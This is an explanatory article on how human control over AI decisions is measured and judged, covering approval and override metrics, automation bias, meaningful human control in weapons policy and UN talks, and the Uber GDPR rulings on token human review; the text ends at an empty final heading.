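# Measuring Human Control over AI Decisions: Agency Scores, Human Sign-off and Their Validity

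## What it means to measure human control

Human control over AI decisions is people's ability to direct what an automated system does, step in when it errs and answer for the result. European law requires human involvement in some automated decisions, and armed forces and companies promise it for others. A more demanding standard, *meaningful human control*, requires people to direct the system well enough to shape what it does and to answer for it. No instrument measures this directly, so organisations that have to demonstrate control count related things, such as approvals, overrides or the minutes a reviewer spent on a case.

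Suppose a bank uses an AI system to look for fraud. The system scans every account and recommends freezing some of them. An employee clicks "approve" on each recommendation, and the account is frozen. At the end of the year, the bank reports that humans made 100% of its decisions to freeze accounts.

The figure shows that an employee clicked to approve every freeze. It would be the same whether the employee checked the transactions in each file and agreed with the machine, cleared the queue without opening anything, or doubted half the recommendations but had no permission to reject them. It also leaves out all the accounts that the system scanned and passed over, on which no human made a decision. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when AI companies let AI agents do their research, a formal human authorisation may not amount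 to a human decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that declaring oversight does not prove it exists, and asks for evidence on rejections and the reasons for them, on time spent and on whether reviewers are free to refuse.

### Two families of measure

The bank's 100% is the share of AI actions that a named person signed off. This is the simplest *human-signature metric*, meaning any measure based on recorded human approval. More detailed metrics from the same log include the *override rate*, which is the share of AI recommendations that the human reviewer changes or rejects, and *review time*, which is the time between showing a person a recommendation and recording that person's decision. All of these are easy to collect because the software already logs the clicks.

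A *human-agency metric* is any score or level that represents how much people shape an AI system's decisions. People build these metrics for different purposes. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), written for supply chains, gives an agent a score between 0 and 1 by combining how much initiative it takes with how often it stops to ask for knowledge, approval or preferences after receiving a task. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), which concerns personal AI agents, proposes an "Agentic Oversight Index" (AOI). The index starts from the net value an agent delivers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and subtracts a penalty for the human oversight burden P, which includes supervision time and frequency of intervention. With delivered value fixed, ∂AOI/∂P = −λ, where λ is a positive constant, so every extra unit of human oversight lowers the score by the same amount. This suits a buyer who wants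 an assistant that needs little supervision, but a regulator who read a high score as a sign of strong oversight would be mistaken.

The two family names are working labels for measures that go by many names, and neither has a settled definition. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) found many established metrics for fairness but little research on quantifiable metrics for human agency and oversight.

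Even measures with the same name can give different results. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, gives two formulas for how often a human intervenes, one averaged over tasks and the other over the steps within them. If an agent takes 1,000 steps on each task and a supervisor intervenes once per task, the supervisor has intervened in 100% of the tasks but 0.1% of the steps.

### Loops and ladders

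Most descriptions of human control start with whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. With a human *in the loop*, the system suggests an action and proceeds only if a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, it acts unless a person intervenes. With the human *out of the loop*, it acts without human involvement. *Defining AI Agents* adapts these definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The bank's employee is in the loop. If accounts froze automatically after ten minutes unless the employee objected, the employee would be on the loop.

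The loop labels are a coarse version of an older idea, the scale of automation levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978, with ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected, but such scales are still used. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a method for scoring the risks of AI agents, rates autonomy from 1 to 5, with "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" as the two lowest levels.

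On a single ladder of automation, each step up is also a step down in human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that automation and human control are separate quantities and gives each its own axis. A camera and an airbag are both highly automated, so the ladder would place them together, even though the photographer still controls the picture and nobody has time to control an airbag. Playing the piano is all human control and no automation, while a land mine has little of either.

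Ladders also combine different stages of the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 to separate four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the bank, the machine gathers and analyses the data alone, and a person becomes involved only when an action has to be chosen. Placing the bank at level 5 describes only that choice and does not show who decided what counts as suspicious.

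In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, think it is too simple to judge control by whether a person is in the loop when a system acts. Commanders can set limits beforehand on where, when and how the system may act. For a defensive weapon that must respond faster than any operator could, such prior control may be the only feasible kind. A system with nobody in the loop can therefore still be under tight human limits. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that someone is in control because there is a takeover button.

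Averaging makes the measurement worse because a company-wide share can't show how control differs between lines of research. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may stay somewhat involved in most of a company's research while AI leads every task in one particular line.

### Control in name only

*Nominal human control* means that a person is formally in charge but has little or no influence on the outcome. The term has come up in the United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons. Boardman and McNeish call this an "illusion of human control", in which the person lacks the time, the understanding or the means to affect what the system does. They also mention the "moral crumple zone", a human whose main function is to absorb the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

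People can lose control over decisions even when the oversight arrangement is sound. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives an example similar to the bank's. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers formally made every decision about custody or rehabilitation but, by the EDPS's account, frequently followed the tool.

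Nominal control and automation bias often occur together, but they are different faults. An employee who notices when an account freeze is wrong but isn't allowed to reject it has nominal control without automation bias. More authority would help this employee. It would not help one who trusts the system too readily, and who may still approve a freeze on an account whose file shows only a salary and rent, despite having full authority and plenty of time.

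A good reviewer approves a good recommendation, so agreement with the machine is not by itself a symptom of either fault. How the reviewer reached the decision is what matters. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications of large language models, separates ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Both leave the same entry in the log. *LAAF* also repeats a common warning that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the machine writes fluently enough.

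### Four questions to ask of a proxy

Nobody can observe human control directly, and people disagree about what it means. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) calls such things abstract concepts. Researchers can measure them only through a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the concept. The paper distinguishes whether a definition captures what people care about from whether an instrument captures the definition, two questions that are often confused. Both are open for human control. Some philosophers, for instance, ask whether a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and whether an outcome can be traced to someone who understood the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing), but an approval log doesn't record either.

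*Validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it captures. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, stress that validity depends on how a score is interpreted and used, so the same number can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. The bank's 100% is good evidence that an employee approved every freeze, but not that employees made the decisions.

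A proxy has content validity if it covers the whole concept it is meant to measure. Proxies that lack it usually measure only the part that is easy to measure. An approval count, for example, doesn't show whether the employee had the authority to refuse. Using several proxies helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models build and test, lists five conditions for effective human review and gives an indicator for each. The indicator for time compares the median review time with the time available for a decision. The indicator for independent judgement is the share of cases in which reviewers wrote down their own view before seeing the machine's.

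A proxy should also agree with other measures of the same thing, which goes by the name of convergent validity. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) collects formulas for how far people lean on AI advice, and two of them make a useful pair:

- agreement fraction = decisions that match the system's ÷ all decisions
- switch fraction = decisions the person changed to match the system's ÷ decisions in which they disagreed at first

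Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, handle 100 cases each. Ana initially disagrees with the machine in 10 cases and keeps to her view every time. Ben initially disagrees in 40 and gives way in 30 of them. Both have an agreement fraction of 90%, but Ana's switch fraction is zero and Ben's is 75%. This difference doesn't show up in a log that records only final decisions.

A proxy can also be tested by whether it predicts what people care about, such as errors caught. If employees who spend five minutes on a case catch no more wrongful freezes than those who spend five seconds, review time is a poor guide to control. Such testing is difficult partly because it is hard to find something to check the proxy against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) omits the comparison with an accepted standard because the concepts it examines have no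 gold-standard measure. A narrower test uses a *seeded error*, a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether reviewers notice it. Whoever planted the error knows the right answer. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing AI companies' most consequential decisions this way, by mixing flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones humans override.

The override rate is hard to interpret without an anchor of this sort. Suppose audits show that 3% of the bank's recommended freezes are mistakes, or 300 in every 10,000. An employee who overrides none of the 10,000 has let all 300 mistakes through and, in the words of *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". An employee who overrides exactly 300 looks much better but may have picked the wrong 300. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* calls for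 reviews of individual cases alongside the rates, since a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight.

The proxy may stop working once managers judge people by it, because a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). If the bank demands a 5% override rate, its employees can meet it by reversing freezes at random. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes questions for EU institutions about whether they have performance indicators for oversight, such as error detection rate and override frequency, and whether management reviews them. The EDPS offers the list for self-assessment and says it is not a formal compliance test, so less depends on the answers. Managers who see these figures every quarter may still start to treat them as targets.

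Seeded errors are harder to game, but Pistillo and colleagues expect them to overstate how often reviewers catch real errors, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A measure can also slowly change how people understand the thing it measures, which is why *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats a measure's consequences as part of its validity. For example, a bank that reports override rates for long enough may come to equate human control with the override rate.

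One response is to make claims about control that records can refute. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose this for AI agents at financial firms in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. One of their autonomy tiers requires a person to approve every material action, and a firm's claim to meet that requirement fails if its logs show that people approve actions reflexively. This is much better than counting signatures, but an employee who knows that auditors look for instant approvals can still open the file, wait a minute and approve the action without reviewing it.

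## What military and philosophical accounts of human control require

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a campaign about weapons. British ministers had promised that the country's weapons would always be under human control, and in 2013 Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns against weapons' harm to civilians, asked what kind of control they meant. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was intended to exclude a person who fires whenever a light comes on. Researchers have since applied the phrase to surgical robots, truck convoys, medical diagnosis and content moderation (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021, *Meaningful human control*).

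### Operator, commander and weapon

Article 36 listed three requirements for human control. First, operators and planners need to know what is in the target area, why an object was suggested as a target, what the mission is for, and what immediate and longer-term effects the weapon will have there. Second, a human must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. An approval click records only the positive action and the name of the person who took it.

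Any measure of human control over attacks also depends on what counts as an individual attack. If a commander launches a weapon that circles over a valley for a week and hits forty vehicles, one decision covers forty strikes, and by the last strike the information behind that decision is a week old. Two armies could both report human control over 100% of their attacks, even if one approved each strike separately and the other approved a week of strikes at once.

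In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) warned against defining meaningful human control so strictly that weapons in ordinary use would fail the definition. Soldiers have long fired at targets they couldn't see, and homing missiles steer themselves after launch. Horowitz and Scharre's own definition has three parts. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that their actions are lawful. Third, designers test the weapon, and armed forces train the operators, well enough for control to be effective. Under this third part, much of the control happens during testing and training, long before anyone fires.

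Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* for a UN meeting of experts. They started from two claims they expected most people to accept: a machine should not apply force without any human control, and a human who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. They then named four elements of meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. They described control as extending from the design of a weapon before a war to the investigations after it.

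None of these papers divides the work neatly between operator, commander and weapon, so some cells in this table are inferences.

| | Operator | Commander | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Starts each attack by a positive action, knowing the target, the setting and the likely effects | Plans with the same information and answers for the outcome | Must let people see why an object came up as a target |
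| Horowitz and Scharre | Decides consciously and knows enough to judge that the attack is lawful | Makes sure that operators have the training they need | Has a design and a test record that make control effective |
| Roff and Moyes | Judges and acts in time, and can intervene | Knows the outcome sought, the technology and the context, and is accountable | Is predictable, reliable and transparent |

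The last column grows over the three years. Article 36's list is almost entirely about people, whereas Roff and Moyes put the technology first, with good reason, because information about a target is of little use to someone who can't tell what the weapon will do with it. Establishing control therefore requires someone to test the machine, however detailed the record of the operator's conduct.

### The American wording

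Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not use the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". It instead requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A working group led by Scharre drafted the directive, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

Control is a relation between a person and what the weapon does, so a commander may think hard before launching a weapon and still lack control because nobody can then predict or recall it. The word "appropriate" also leaves the level of judgement open. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that no single level suits every weapon, and that human judgement need not mean manual control, since people can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The requirement concerns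 what a weapon's design allows rather than what an operator did on a given day. The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does.

The directive's more concrete parts require realistic testing, training, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. They also require senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An auditor could check whether these requirements were met, but would find it much harder to check whether the level of judgement in a given operation was appropriate, because the directive sets no threshold.

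This text may change, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on a *Washington Post* story, so the 2023 revision was still the latest public version then.

### Tracking and tracing

Military definitions list what people need to have control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) asked what makes control meaningful. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people have the control that responsibility requires if their action comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Two people walking past a shop may look the same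 to an onlooker, but one who would have gone in if given a good reason has this control, and one acting under a compulsion does not.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the idea of human control to whole systems of people and machines and proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing. Tracking concerns how the system responds to human reasons, and tracing concerns the people behind an outcome.

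To check tracking, an evaluator first settles whose reasons matter in the situation and what they are. The evaluator then changes one of those reasons, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the system's behaviour changes too. Finally, the evaluator changes something that should make no difference and sees whether the behaviour stays the same. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, which tracks only temperature because its mercury moves when the room's temperature changes and does not respond to humidity. Similarly, a person who always takes the job with the higher salary tracks money and not necessarily the interest of the work.

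A seeded error is a crude test of tracking. The tester changes the facts so that the right answer changes, then checks whether the decision changes to match.

Tracing starts from an outcome and follows the chain back from the operator to the commander who deployed the system and the engineers who built it. At least one person in that chain must have understood, or been in a position to understand, what the system could do and what effects it might have. The same person must also have understood that others could rightly hold them responsible. This person may be a designer who was nowhere near the event. If the chain contains only an engineer who understands the machine but regards its use as somebody else's business, and a general who accepts full responsibility for the machine without understanding it, the condition is not met.

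A land mine can meet the tracing condition but fails the tracking condition. The soldier who lays it may know exactly what it does and accept responsibility for the result. But the mine responds to weight, so it explodes under an enemy soldier, a medic or a child alike, even though the most important reason for or against the explosion depends on who steps on it.

A system can pass tracking and fail tracing. Imagine a ship's gun with software that learned from recordings of thousands of engagements. It fires at incoming missiles and holds fire for airliners, fishing boats and aircraft in distress, as the crew would want. The developers can't explain how it tells them apart or where it would go wrong. The captain knows only that it has worked so far, and each side assumes that the other has checked it. The gun responds to the right reasons, but nobody has the understanding of it that tracing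 requires. In practice, this would also weaken any claim that the gun passes tracking, since people who don't understand a system can vouch only for the situations they have already seen.

Suppose a different captain has the same gun, but has studied the test results and knows that the software is unreliable near busy ferry routes. This captain switches it on only in open sea, limits the area and hours in which it may fire, and accepts responsibility for what it does there. When a missile arrives, the gun destroys it before anyone could have approved the shot. The gun could still meet both conditions, even with nobody in the loop. Boardman and McNeish's point that commanders can exercise control beforehand therefore has a philosophical basis too.

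The bank employee who approves every account freeze shows the opposite, because the signature is genuine but the decision fails both conditions. Suppose that the software flags accounts because they resemble past cases in some way nobody has examined. It freezes an account that shows only a salary and rent, and would have frozen it whatever the customer's circumstances, so tracking fails. Tracing also fails, because no one in the chain has the understanding it requires. The employee doesn't know what makes the software flag an account, the vendor doesn't know how the bank uses the software, and the manager who bought it thinks of it as a filing tool.

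The hard part of tracking is choosing the relevant reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask how to define the relevant human in a given circumstance. The bank wants to limit its losses, and customers want access to their money. Software that perfectly followed the bank's wishes would track the bank's reasons, but it might ignore the ones that matter most to the person whose account it freezes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so anyone who measures tracking has to take a moral position before collecting any data. Even a perfect result would not establish human control, because the theory's two conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient.

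### Attempts to make the idea usable

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, most of them engineers, designers and philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to turn tracking and tracing into properties that a designer could build for. They derived four:

1. People have stated explicitly in which morally loaded situations the system ought to operate, and it stays within them.
2. The humans and the AI agents have appropriate and compatible representations, so that they don't work from clashing pictures of the task and of each other.
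3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI agents do and what humans do who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The statement of permitted situations extends an idea from the car industry. Manufacturers define the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated driving system can work, and the driver is responsible outside those limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones. They observe that a hammer can serve as a weapon but is properly used for driving nails.

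Two scenarios in the paper show the kinds of problem that the properties can help identify. In one, a car can finish a whole trip by itself, and the maker's advertising stresses this. The driver must still stay alert throughout and take over when an alarm sounds, but the car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention. The driver's responsibility is probably greater than their ability, since people are poor at watching a machine that almost never needs them. In the other scenario, an employer uses AI to score recorded job interviews. The software links facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity, and the employer sets the pass mark without receiving any explanation of the scores. The employer hopes that this will make the staff more diverse. But the software learned from interviews with current employees and their performance reviews, so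 it may well favour people who resemble them. The system may therefore be tracking the wrong thing even though the employer has full authority over it.

The group identified the four properties through structured brainstorming, collecting ideas and sorting them into themes. This is a reasonable way to find requirements, but it doesn't show that systems with these properties are under better control than systems without them.

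*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022), written for people who use weapons, lists five elements of control: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Weaponeering is the military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target. Context control means limiting the conditions in which the weapon operates. Prediction is the most promising of the five for measurement, because if a commander writes down before an attack what the weapon is likely to do, an investigator can later compare the forecast with what happened. A commander who is regularly surprised by a weapon doesn't control it very well, even if they signed off on its use.

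Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, have studied teams of soldiers and machines and run experiments on how to measure control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues, treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines over a long period. Several people may share control, some exercising it beforehand and others in real time. This is closer to how armed forces work than the picture of one operator at one screen, but it makes control harder to measure, because a log from the screen covers only a small part of the arrangement.

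Research on automated driving has gone furthest towards quantifying human control. Simeon Calvert and other researchers at Delft have developed ways to analyse how far drivers, vehicles and the traffic system around them satisfy tracking and tracing. This is easier on roads because traffic rules already state many of the relevant reasons. Most offices and battlefields have no equivalent rules that engineers could adopt directly.

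### Is the term too vague?

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, argues that the phrase owes much of its popularity to its imprecision. Governments that want to ban autonomous weapons and those that want to build them can both endorse it because each can interpret it differently. Crootof proposes treating the existing law of war as a floor, so that no interpretation of the phrase may weaken the protections civilians already have.

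In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Moyes defended the breadth of the word "meaningful". He argued that it is general enough to express a principle and suggests something human, not merely administrative or technical. Lawyers also regularly use open terms such as "reasonable" and "proportionate". But courts give those terms content by deciding cases, and no court has had the chance to do the same for "meaningful" control of autonomous weapons, so until one does, each defence ministry can interpret the word roughly as it wants.

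Scott Robbins (2023) also argues, in *The Many Meanings of Meaningful Human Control*, that academic writers use the phrase as if its meaning were obvious, while their proposals would have designers do different things. The frameworks of Kwik and of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly support his point. A commander could satisfy all of Kwik's elements with a weapon that has no explicit moral limits in its design.

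Jovana Davidovic's *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023) identifies at least five purposes for which people call for human control: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. These purposes can conflict. If a hospital finds that its AI system makes fewer mistakes when doctors don't correct it, someone who wants human control for safety should want less of it, but someone who thinks a patient is owed a human decision about whether to continue treatment will still want a doctor to decide, even if that means more mistakes.

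Davidovic proposes stating the purpose of oversight first and then designing the oversight to serve it. Measurement should follow the same order. Seeded errors are relevant to safety, but a reviewer could catch every one without settling whether the process respects dignity. Naming an approver helps with accountability but may not improve safety. The objection is therefore serious for any single score of human control. It is less serious for minimum conditions, because a person without information, time or the power to refuse can do little to serve any of the five purposes.

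### The UN talks

Governments have been trying to agree on the wording for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then revised the draft from session to session.

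The phrase in the draft was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It puts the American word next to the campaigners' word and qualifies both. Delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The version of that December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has no definition of it either, but lists measures by which states should ensure it:

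- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics
- effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the system itself without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
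- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

Several of these measures are easy to count. An inspector could read the maximum duration, area and number of engagements from a mission order. None of the measures requires a human to approve each target. The draft also covers the rest of a weapon's life, with legal reviews, realistic testing, training and steps to reduce automation bias. Its approach is very different from measuring an approval rate and fairly close to that of Roff and Moyes.

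The text was provisional, and later versions changed it. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, commented on a July draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It urged states to keep the paragraph on human judgement and control, with its specific measures, and the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also asked them to restore a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon, and an autonomous weapon could strike it based on the morning's information. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the rule would keep weapons away from targets where tracking is most likely to fail.

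The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after heavy last-minute cuts. American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an account of the *Washington Post* story by the Indian news agency IANS. The *Post* based its story on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The Xinhua report by 谭 adds that requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation and for ethical considerations were also removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged what remained a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

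References to control and human judgement survived, but governments disagree about their force. Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In a separate United Nations transcript, another delegation said it wanted to keep the concept because it is necessary for determining who is legally responsible if a weapon's operation leads to a war crime. This reasoning is close to that behind tracing. The Turkish statement is compatible with it, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon without steering it at every moment, but a treaty would have to state what else the commander must do.

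Even what counts as part of the weapon is uncertain. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find and attack a target without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. Under the looser wording, a network of sensors, software and launchers may count as one system, and the parts that find, confirm and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. Such changes make it difficult to trace a strike back to a person who understood the system.

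The review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, which was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, ran over into the Saturday morning. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the mandate shrank during the last night. A proposal at about two o'clock was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

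The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will not decide whether to make it binding until the drafting is done. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law adequate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss presidency called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules to preserve meaningful human control. For at least the next two years, the CCW will have no agreed standard for judging an army's claim to be in control.

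### Conditions for human control

The accounts differ in wording and emphasis, but six conditions can be drawn from them:

- authority to refuse, limit or stop what the system does, in proportion to the responsibility that the person carries
- information about the case, the system and the setting that is good enough to judge whether an action is lawful and right
- time to use that information, whether before the system starts or while it is running
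- competence, which takes training and also a system predictable enough for a trained person to foresee what it will do
- responsiveness to reasons, so that the system's behaviour changes when a relevant human reason changes
- a traceable responsible person, who understood the system and knew that others could hold them to account for it

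## What courts and regulators count as real human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts automated decisions only when they are "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make one only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

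If the bank that looks for fraud lets its software freeze accounts unaided, it needs one of the three exceptions and must give customers meaningful information about the logic involved. If an employee really decides, Article 22 doesn't apply. The bank therefore has an incentive to have someone click "approve" on each freeze. Without a test of what that person does, one token reviewer could remove the protection for every customer.

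The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that, under EU data protection regulators' 2018 guidelines, human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Metikoš also reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has limited the GDPR's right to an explanation of an algorithm to fully automated decisions, so people may have no such right when a human formally makes the decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it. The Austrian regulator had taken a broader view in 2020, which Metikoš hopes will prevail.

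### Uber's two reviewers

The Amsterdam court developed its test in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Members of a risk team then investigated, following internal protocols that required them to look at facts beyond the software's output. Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

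In March 2021 a lower court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq. On 4 April 2023 the appeal court disagreed about three of the drivers. It held that Uber had not shown that the employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group, had brought the cases in support of the drivers.

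Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers in Kraków had, or how they influenced the outcome. The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court also had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

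The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

The lower court was satisfied with a description of the two-person procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference. Two signatures on each deactivation would not have provided that evidence. More useful evidence would have been the share of software alerts that the team rejected, the number of drivers it heard, and how often a driver's explanation changed the result. The interview is weaker evidence than the fourth driver's defeat might suggest, because an employee can hold an interview after already making the decision. Scheduling short calls would therefore not be enough to serve the ruling's purpose.

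The Ola case was mainly about disclosure. Drivers asked for information including their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and the court ordered Ola to give them enough information to understand or challenge the company's decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the case records the same standard, that monitoring must be meaningful and not just a token act. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes that the court treated as automated decisions across the two companies' cases: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

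A test that depends on a human reviewer is hard to apply to ride assignment and pricing. A person can investigate a deactivation but could not sensibly approve the price of every ride. The appeal court nevertheless found that Uber's pricing affected drivers considerably, because successive pricing decisions together determined their income. In 2026 a foundation, WIE International, brought a collective claim alleging that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides automatically, according to a document published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary. If the claim succeeds, Uber would need either a legal exception or some form of human control over the rules instead of over each ride.

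In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers with no human reviewer. It was the second-largest GDPR fine so far, according to Reuters (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator, CNIL, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or blocked them for low ratings.

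Uber has appealed. It says that the suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The authority disputes the second claim. Its position on temporary suspensions implies that a later human check doesn't excuse an automatic decision that has already cost a driver several days' income. An audit that looked only at final decisions would miss these suspensions.

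### When a score is the decision

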